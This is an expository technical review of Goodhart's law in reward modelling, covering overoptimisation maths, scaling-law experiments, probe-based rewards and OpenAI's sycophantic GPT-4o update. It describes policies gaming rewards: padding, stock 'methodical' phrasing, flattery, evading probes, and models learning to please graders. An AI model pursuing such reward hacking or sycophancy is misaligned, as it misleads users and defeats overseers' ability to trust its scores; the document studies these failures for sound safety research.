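*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can undermine its relation to the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. An answer with an unusually high score is probably good, but its score is probably also too high by chance. If a reward model's scores vary a little with irrelevant wording, the top-scoring answer will tend to be one whose wording happened to raise its score.

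In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The model may be too simple to score them well. For example, if its training answers had at most three citations and it learned that each citation adds a point, it will give a huge score to an answer with 40. The relation between an answer's features and its quality may also be different for these answers, as with strings of stray symbols, where patterns learned from ordinary prose don't apply. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

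Causal Goodhart occurs when optimisation changes something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which a reward model may reward because informative answers tend to be longer. If developers only select the longest of several ordinary answers, it is still likely to be informative, but if they train a policy that learns to pad its answers, length no longer indicates how informative an answer is.

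Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A company could similarly slip comparisons into the training data to make a reward model favour its products. A policy could also be the adversary if it had its own goals and used high scores to further them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumes that its models were too weak for this and warns that its measurements may not extrapolate to models capable of it.

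The categories overlap, since an adversary has to work through one of the other three mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart is also an odd case, because the relation between score and quality doesn't collapse.

### Ordinary noise

The regressional case is easy to work out. Let an answer's proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is its quality and X is the error, and let V and X be independent standard normal variables. The expected quality of an answer with score u is

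E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The score U has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 answers has an expected score of 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Its expected quality is half that, or 2.29.

| Answers drawn | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
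|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, and the gap between score and quality more than doubles from the first row to the last. Quality also rises, though, and drawing more answers never lowers it. A perfect judge would have found an answer of quality 3.24, so the noise reduces the quality of the chosen answer by about 0.95.

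*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to correct, by using Bayes' rule. Here that means halving every score. The halved scores are accurate estimates of quality on average, but the ranking is unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same answer. The correction affects the choice only if some answers have noisier scores than others and the developer knows which ones.

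### Rare, enormous errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. Its probability of exceeding a large x falls roughly as 1/x³, so an error ten times as large is only about a thousand times as rare.

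The next table keeps quality standard normal and compares this error with a normal error of the same variance, which is 3.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 3 is better evidence of quality than a score of 100. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually means that both are fairly high. If the error has heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it is little evidence of the answer's quality. The same calculation gives an expected quality of about 0.7 for the highest-scoring of 100 answers, and about 0.35 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

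*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normal errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

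### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

The usual KL penalty should stop a policy from chasing rare errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors it need not.

Take the t-distributed errors again, and suppose a policy changes so that 1% of its answers have an error above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least 10. About one answer in a billion had such an error before, so the KL divergence is roughly

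0.01 × log(0.01 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.16

If the policy instead gives one answer in 100,000 an error above a million, the average score still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With standard normal errors, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50.

If the score is heavy-tailed, its average can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence must have almost the same average quality as the original. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the divergence it penalises is already close to zero. Kwa and colleagues showed that the argument also applies to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

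The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still improve quality. The policies in the proof are also no better than the original, rather than worse. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit when errors and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

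### Testing the tails of two reward models

A language model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so their scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling.

Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret because one outlier may indicate a heavy tail. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never have written it. A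 policy that used this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35.

These results suggest light tails, but they come from two fairly small models, and a better search might have found higher scores. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality also can't explain why policies trained against learned reward models lose quality in practice. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality.

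### Errors that accompany bad answers

Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which selecting for high scores fails because the error depends on quality. Quality is standard normal, and the score is exact except for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, because these are more common than exceptional answers. They state that expected quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving expected quality.

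Quality can also fall well below its starting point. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as "exponential tilting". The policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(score / β)

where π_ref is the original policy. If the score equals quality, Gans proves that tilting can't lower average quality. Gans also warns that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

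A simple mixture shows how. Suppose the score is half quality and half a spurious feature, such as flattery. As the penalty weakens, average quality changes at the rate

d E[quality] / d(1/β) = Cov(quality, score) = ½ Var(quality) + ½ Cov(quality, flattery)

The first term always raises quality, while the second lowers it if flattering answers tend to be worse. Quality falls overall once the second outweighs the first. Both terms depend on the current policy's answers, so optimising the same score can raise quality at first and lower it later, even if the reward model doesn't change.

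Suppose the original policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt. Ordinary answers (89.9%) have a quality of 0 and no flattery, so they score 0. Good answers (10%) have a quality of 2 and no flattery, so they score 1. Flattering answers (0.1%) have a quality of −1 and a flattery of 5, so they score 2.

| 1/β | Good answers | Flattering answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
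| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60.7% | 12.2% | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 1.56 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 19.8% | 79.8% | 1.79 | −0.40 |

The policy at first mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, because flattering answers are so rare, but later it replaces good answers with flattering ones. No score exceeds 2, so heavy tails don't contribute to the gap, and the KL penalty is active in every row after the first. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.97 under the original policy, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary answers would have found almost nothing wrong.

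### A fixed budget of effort

Quality and error can also trade off because both draw on the same limited resources. For example, a policy with a limit on answer length can use its words to check facts or to sound warm. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) builds on a 1991 result in economics by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

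In Wang and Huang's model, quality has N dimensions, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N with diminishing returns. The agent is driven partly by the evaluation and partly by the true goal. If the true weight of dimension i is wᵢ and its weight in the evaluation is rᵢ, the agent behaves as if the weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

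where λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the ideal allocation would, and that total quality falls short of the ideal.

Suppose warmth and accuracy both have true weight 1, but the evaluation measures only warmth, with weight 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then acts as if warmth had weight 1 and accuracy had weight 0.5. If quality on each dimension is the square root of the share of effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on warmth and 20% on accuracy. This gives a total quality of 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

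Wang and Huang call their axioms minimal and describe reward hacking as inevitable, but an important part of that conclusion follows from the weights they assume. Unmeasured dimensions get less effort because the model gives them less weight relative to their true value. An agent can also improve during training and still fall short of the ideal, so the theorem doesn't predict that optimisation will make a policy worse.

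It is also unclear which qualities count as unmeasured when the evaluation is a single score. Wang and Huang treat a scalar score as covering one dimension, but w·h can respond to accuracy, warmth and many other qualities at once. If its weights on those qualities were proportional to the true weights, using a single score would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang's model also requires every rᵢ to be positive, so it does not cover a reward model that penalises something valuable, such as an appropriate caveat. They acknowledge, too, that work on a measured dimension may improve an unmeasured one.

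One of Wang and Huang's corollaries seems to be wrong. They claim that when returns to effort are the same everywhere, a measured dimension gets too much effort exactly when its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true weight. But if three dimensions each have true weight 1 and the evaluation weights them 1.2, 10 and 0, then with λ = 0.5 and square-root returns, the first gets about 4% of the effort instead of the ideal 33%, even though the evaluation overweights it, because the second takes nearly everything. The relative sizes of the distortions still predict which dimensions gain effort at the expense of others. The paper has no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that the predictions hold for a real reward model.

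### Climbing until the policy meets a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. They studied small decision problems where an agent chooses actions to move between states. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is the dot product of this point with a vector of rewards, so it increases steadily in one direction, just as w·h does.

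The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Suppose the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60 degrees to the right of it. A policy that starts inside the region and is optimised for the proxy moves straight up, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. After four units, the proxy has gained 4 and the true reward 2.

Then the policy meets a wall that leans 45 degrees to the left. It can still raise the proxy by moving up and to the left along the wall, but each unit of movement now adds only 0.71 to the proxy and subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. The true reward falls because the policy has changed direction, not because either reward function has changed. With this proxy, any wall that leans left by more than 30 degrees would make the true reward fall.

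Each time the policy reaches a new limit on what it can achieve, it turns further from the direction of the proxy reward. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between proxy and true reward. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

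(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, ignoring directions in which policies can't differ. In the example, sin 60° ≈ 0.87 and the step along the wall gains only 0.71 per unit, so the policy stops at the wall. Beyond that point, at least one true reward within the permitted angle would fall.

The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and the rule may then offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the stopping point is best in the worst case, as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing during training. If it doesn't, the policy may stop at a worse point, but it still avoids the fall.

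The experiments tested the theory on mazes of up to 14 by 14 squares, randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, and a few other types of problem. The proxies were blends of pairs of random rewards, at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the problem.

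The 19.3% reflects how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate for learned reward models. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the model's policy corresponds to a point with an astronomical number of coordinates. θ is the angle between two complete lists of rewards, each with an entry for every possible action in every state, so a developer can't use the angle between w and v in its place.

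### When is a proxy safe to optimise without limit?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that can be optimised without ever lowering the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. They are unhackable if every change that raises the proxy leaves the true reward the same or higher.

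In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

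This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and those probabilities can change by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues proved that this flexibility rules out any nontrivial unhackable proxy. If the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of the rewards is constant.

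The condition is so strict because average reward is linear. If two linear rewards point in directions that differ by even one degree, their contour lines cross, and at any crossing some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. In the earlier two-axis example, a step along axis 2 does this. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets still allow small variations.

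With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) requires that the points representing the policies not all lie on one line, correcting Skalse and colleagues' statement that two policies with different behaviour were enough. If the points do lie on one line, a linear reward can only rank them in order along it, reverse that order, or tie them all, so no proxy can differ harmlessly from the true reward.

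Nearly every learned reward model is hackable by this definition, so a developer learns little from the label. It applies even when little quality is at stake or training wouldn't reach the harmful policy. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward needn't lead to hacking. Their proof covers decision problems with finitely many states and actions, and they ran no tests on language models.

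### Proxies that correlate with the goal

A more practical definition compares the optimised policy with the one the developer already has. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive for the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

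In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a policy controls a few self-driving cars to improve traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, with human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway sped up while those on the ramps stayed stuck.

The definition yields a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², where

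χ² = (average of π/π_base over the new policy's behaviour) − 1

This quantity, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much more often the new policy does what it does than the base policy did. Subtracting the largest possible error and dividing by ρ gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) )

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. This guarantee doesn't require the error to be independent of quality, and it holds for language models as well as for small decision problems.

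In the flattery example, the policy at 1/β = 3 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.85 in quality, in the original units, and it gains 0.89. At 1/β = 5, the guaranteed and real gains are both close to zero. The guarantee is much looser for independent noise. With standard normal quality and error, it ensures an improvement only up to best-of-12. For best-of-1,000, the guaranteed minimum is a loss of nearly 18 points, although quality rises by 2.29.

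To use the guarantee, a developer also needs to know ρ, which requires some measurement of true quality on the base policy's answers. An error in ρ matters most when the new policy is far from the base policy, because the penalty multiplies √(1 − ρ²) by √χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in traffic, pandemic and blood-sugar simulations, a small grid world, and RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. They also found that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model, so it was an imperfect standard.

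The guarantee uses χ² rather than KL divergence, which can be small even when χ² is very large. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the average that defines KL divergence, but 1,000 to the one that defines χ². In the heavy-tailed example, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.16 to 0.0003 but raises χ² from about 90,000 to about 90 million.

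## How much quality is lost when the score is optimised?

To measure how much quality a policy loses, researchers need to know how good its answers are at every stage of optimisation. Human ratings would be very expensive, so the main experiments replace people with a large reward model. They treat its scores as the true quality and train smaller reward models on its preference labels.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used a policy to generate pairs of answers, labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N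 or reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer beats on proxy score. For an ordinary answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, it has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. So

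KL = E[log(N·u^(N−1))] = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives about 0.6 for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

The gain in gold reward over the original policy, R, closely followed one of two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much the policy gains from optimisation, and β how quickly the gains erode. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they found both formulas by trying several. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

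For best-of-N, the gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Suppose a best-of-N curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the policy would still keep about 66% of its peak gain, and it would take about 24 million to lose all of it. The computation needed to draw answers therefore limits the damage best-of-N can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

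Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same harm, so the two methods aren't comparable at equal KL. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher.

### What moves the peak

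Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, so β alone determined the peak. For example, if α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. However, they tried only two sizes, and both policies were far less capable than current models.

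Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The amount of comparison data had a large effect, but no clean formula was found for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't change it at all.

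### How much does more data help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for the missing formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Each proxy computes its score with a linear head on the last token. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they looked for the N that gave the highest average gold reward.

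With M comparisons, the peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. The fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method. Formulas using M or √M in place of √(log M) fit the data much less well.

Under the fitted √(log M) formula, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. A plain log M formula gives about 11% and fits about as well for the smallest proxy. The advantage of √(log M) is clearer for the larger proxies, at least when the labels contain no noise.

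Part of the improvement may come from longer training. Aouad and colleagues made one pass through the data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy trained on the least data had one weight update and the proxy trained on the most data had 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests the number of updates matters little, but they ran it on different models.

The formula comes from a simple model of selection. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer learns about the rewards of, on average, at most 2pM relevant answers. The best guess for any other answer's reward is the overall mean. The largest of m normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so M comparisons allow an average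 gain of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

The KL budget K, the largest KL divergence the developer allows, sets a second limit. Raising the mean of a normal variable by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies:

gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

The extra 1 makes the bound hold exactly, even when M is small. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of this bound if the comparisons are well chosen.

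They conclude that the KL budget K should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one moves the policy further with no possible gain. If p is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons cover about 600 relevant answers, and the two limits meet at K ≈ 6.4, or best-of-1,600. With 30,000 comparisons, they meet at K ≈ 4.1, or best-of-165. Ten times as much data therefore justifies drawing about ten times as many answers, but adds only about 2.3 to the KL budget. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

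The bound predicts that gold reward will level off, not fall, as optimisation increases. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it too hard wastes effort without making answers worse on average. Learned proxies make systematic errors, which can turn the plateau into a decline. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. Every test answer in the experiment was new, so the theory fits only if its "answers" stand for kinds of answer that recur across prompts.

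Both studies used a gold model in place of people, and neither checked the results with human raters, so the loss that people would notice could be larger. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes overconfident will appear to improve on both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning.

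### Training on a linear probe

When a program can check a task's answers, researchers don't need a gold model. They have used such tasks to study probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states to predict a property such as correctness. A linear probe computes w·h + b, just like a reward head, so using its output as the training reward directly tests what happens when a policy optimises one direction.

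Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a probe on a model of 0.5 billion parameters in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course report. The model had to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

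They then did two training runs with the probe's score as the only reward, apart from a weak KL penalty. One run started from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved at the task, and the other from a model that had learned only from worked examples. The table shows the average scores from the probe and from the program that checked the equations.

| Training step | Improved model: probe | Improved model: checker | Example-trained model: probe | Example-trained model: checker |
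|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, both scores held up for about 20 steps before the checker's score began to fall. In the second, the checker's score fell almost immediately. Yeung and Ramaswamy summarise the losses as 25 and 22 points, but the two figures use different measures. The 25-point loss is the fall in the checker's average score during training, which includes 0.1 for each well-formed wrong answer. The 22-point loss is the fall in accuracy on test problems. By this measure, the improved model lost 31 points, going from 55.0% to 23.6%, and the other model went from 29.0% to 7.3%.

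The policy had learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase and formatting, including "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. Before training on the probe, 15% of the improved model's attempts contained at least three of them, and attempts with more of them were more often correct. By the end of the second run, every attempt contained at least three, and the correlation with correctness had almost disappeared. The probe had apparently learned a style that correlated with correct answers, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

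The same probe thus helped with selection but failed as a reward. Choosing the best of 16 attempts gives a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 1.8, and all 16 attempts come from that policy, which was never trained to score well on the probe. A policy trained against the probe with reinforcement learning can write attempts that the original policy would almost never produce.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training changed what the direction does inside the model. Before training on the probe, pushing hidden states along w affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After training, accuracy at one strength was 8.3 points higher with w than with a random direction. But that test used only about 100 attempts, and at double the strength the difference was −5.2 points, so the 8.3-point gain could easily be noise.

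Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe as a reward only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, on one task and with one run from each starting point. A stronger study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to lower the scores of probes that detect harmful or dishonest answers. In the harmfulness experiments with fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Behaviour improved when the researchers kept refitting the probes during training. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

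The refitted probes used the same labelled texts as the original ones and differed only in the hidden states they were fitted to. The fixed probes must therefore have failed largely because training moved the model's hidden states across the probes' boundary without changing what the model wrote. An ordinary reward model is a separate network with frozen weights, so a policy can affect its score only by changing the text it reads. The failure of fixed probes is thus weaker evidence about ordinary reward heads than it first appears, but the stock phrases in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment would be a problem for both probes and reward heads.

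Even with refitting, a large share of the answers in the harmfulness experiments became garbled, especially with one of the two models, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probes penalised harmful content but didn't reward good answers.

Probe rewards have also worked. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to correct or retract its own false claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by shifting its hidden states. They also multiplied the probe's score by a language model's ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic. The rate at which the model fixed or retracted its mistakes rose through most of the 360 training steps, with no sign of collapse.

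The main result, a 58% reduction in false claims, overstates what the reward achieved. It comes from a full system that also detects doubtful claims, inserts corrections into the text and picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained policy on its own accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so its mistakes could have gone unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues used attention-based probes, which weigh information from many tokens, but say further optimisation might still teach the policy to evade them.

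*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also uses attention-based probes. They detect reward hacking in long answers, and according to the paper, the attention step gives each answer a single score that is robust to the answer's length.

A linear probe also remained accurate after milder optimisation. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a 1-billion-parameter model write five answers to each prompt, and used a probe to label the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. Training on these pairs cut the share of toxic answers from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier did the labelling. But the test had only 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 11% is three answers, and Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once. They also labelled all the pairs before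 training began, so the model had no chance to find new answers that would fool the probe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of deployed models rarely publish enough data to plot a curve, but OpenAI has described a case where changing the rewards apparently made a model worse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

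OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.6, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training begins to encourage flattery. If both signals were linear read-outs of the same hidden state, raising the weight would rotate the combined reward direction towards flattery. OpenAI hasn't said what form its signals took.

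OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial too.

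The thumbs signal may have predicted users' reactions quite accurately. In that case, the failure came from the difference between what people approve of in the moment and what they value. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this explanation, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how much of the problem the new reward caused. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by keeping the reward fixed and optimising it harder, but OpenAI changed the reward, so the episode isn't a clear example of the effect they measured.

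### Learning to please the grader

In most of the experiments above, a policy could gain from a flaw in its reward just by repeating whatever happened to score well. A more capable model may also learn what its grader tends to reward and aim for that. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because if the grader rewards what developers want, a model that aims for a high score acts the same way as one that aims to do what developers want.

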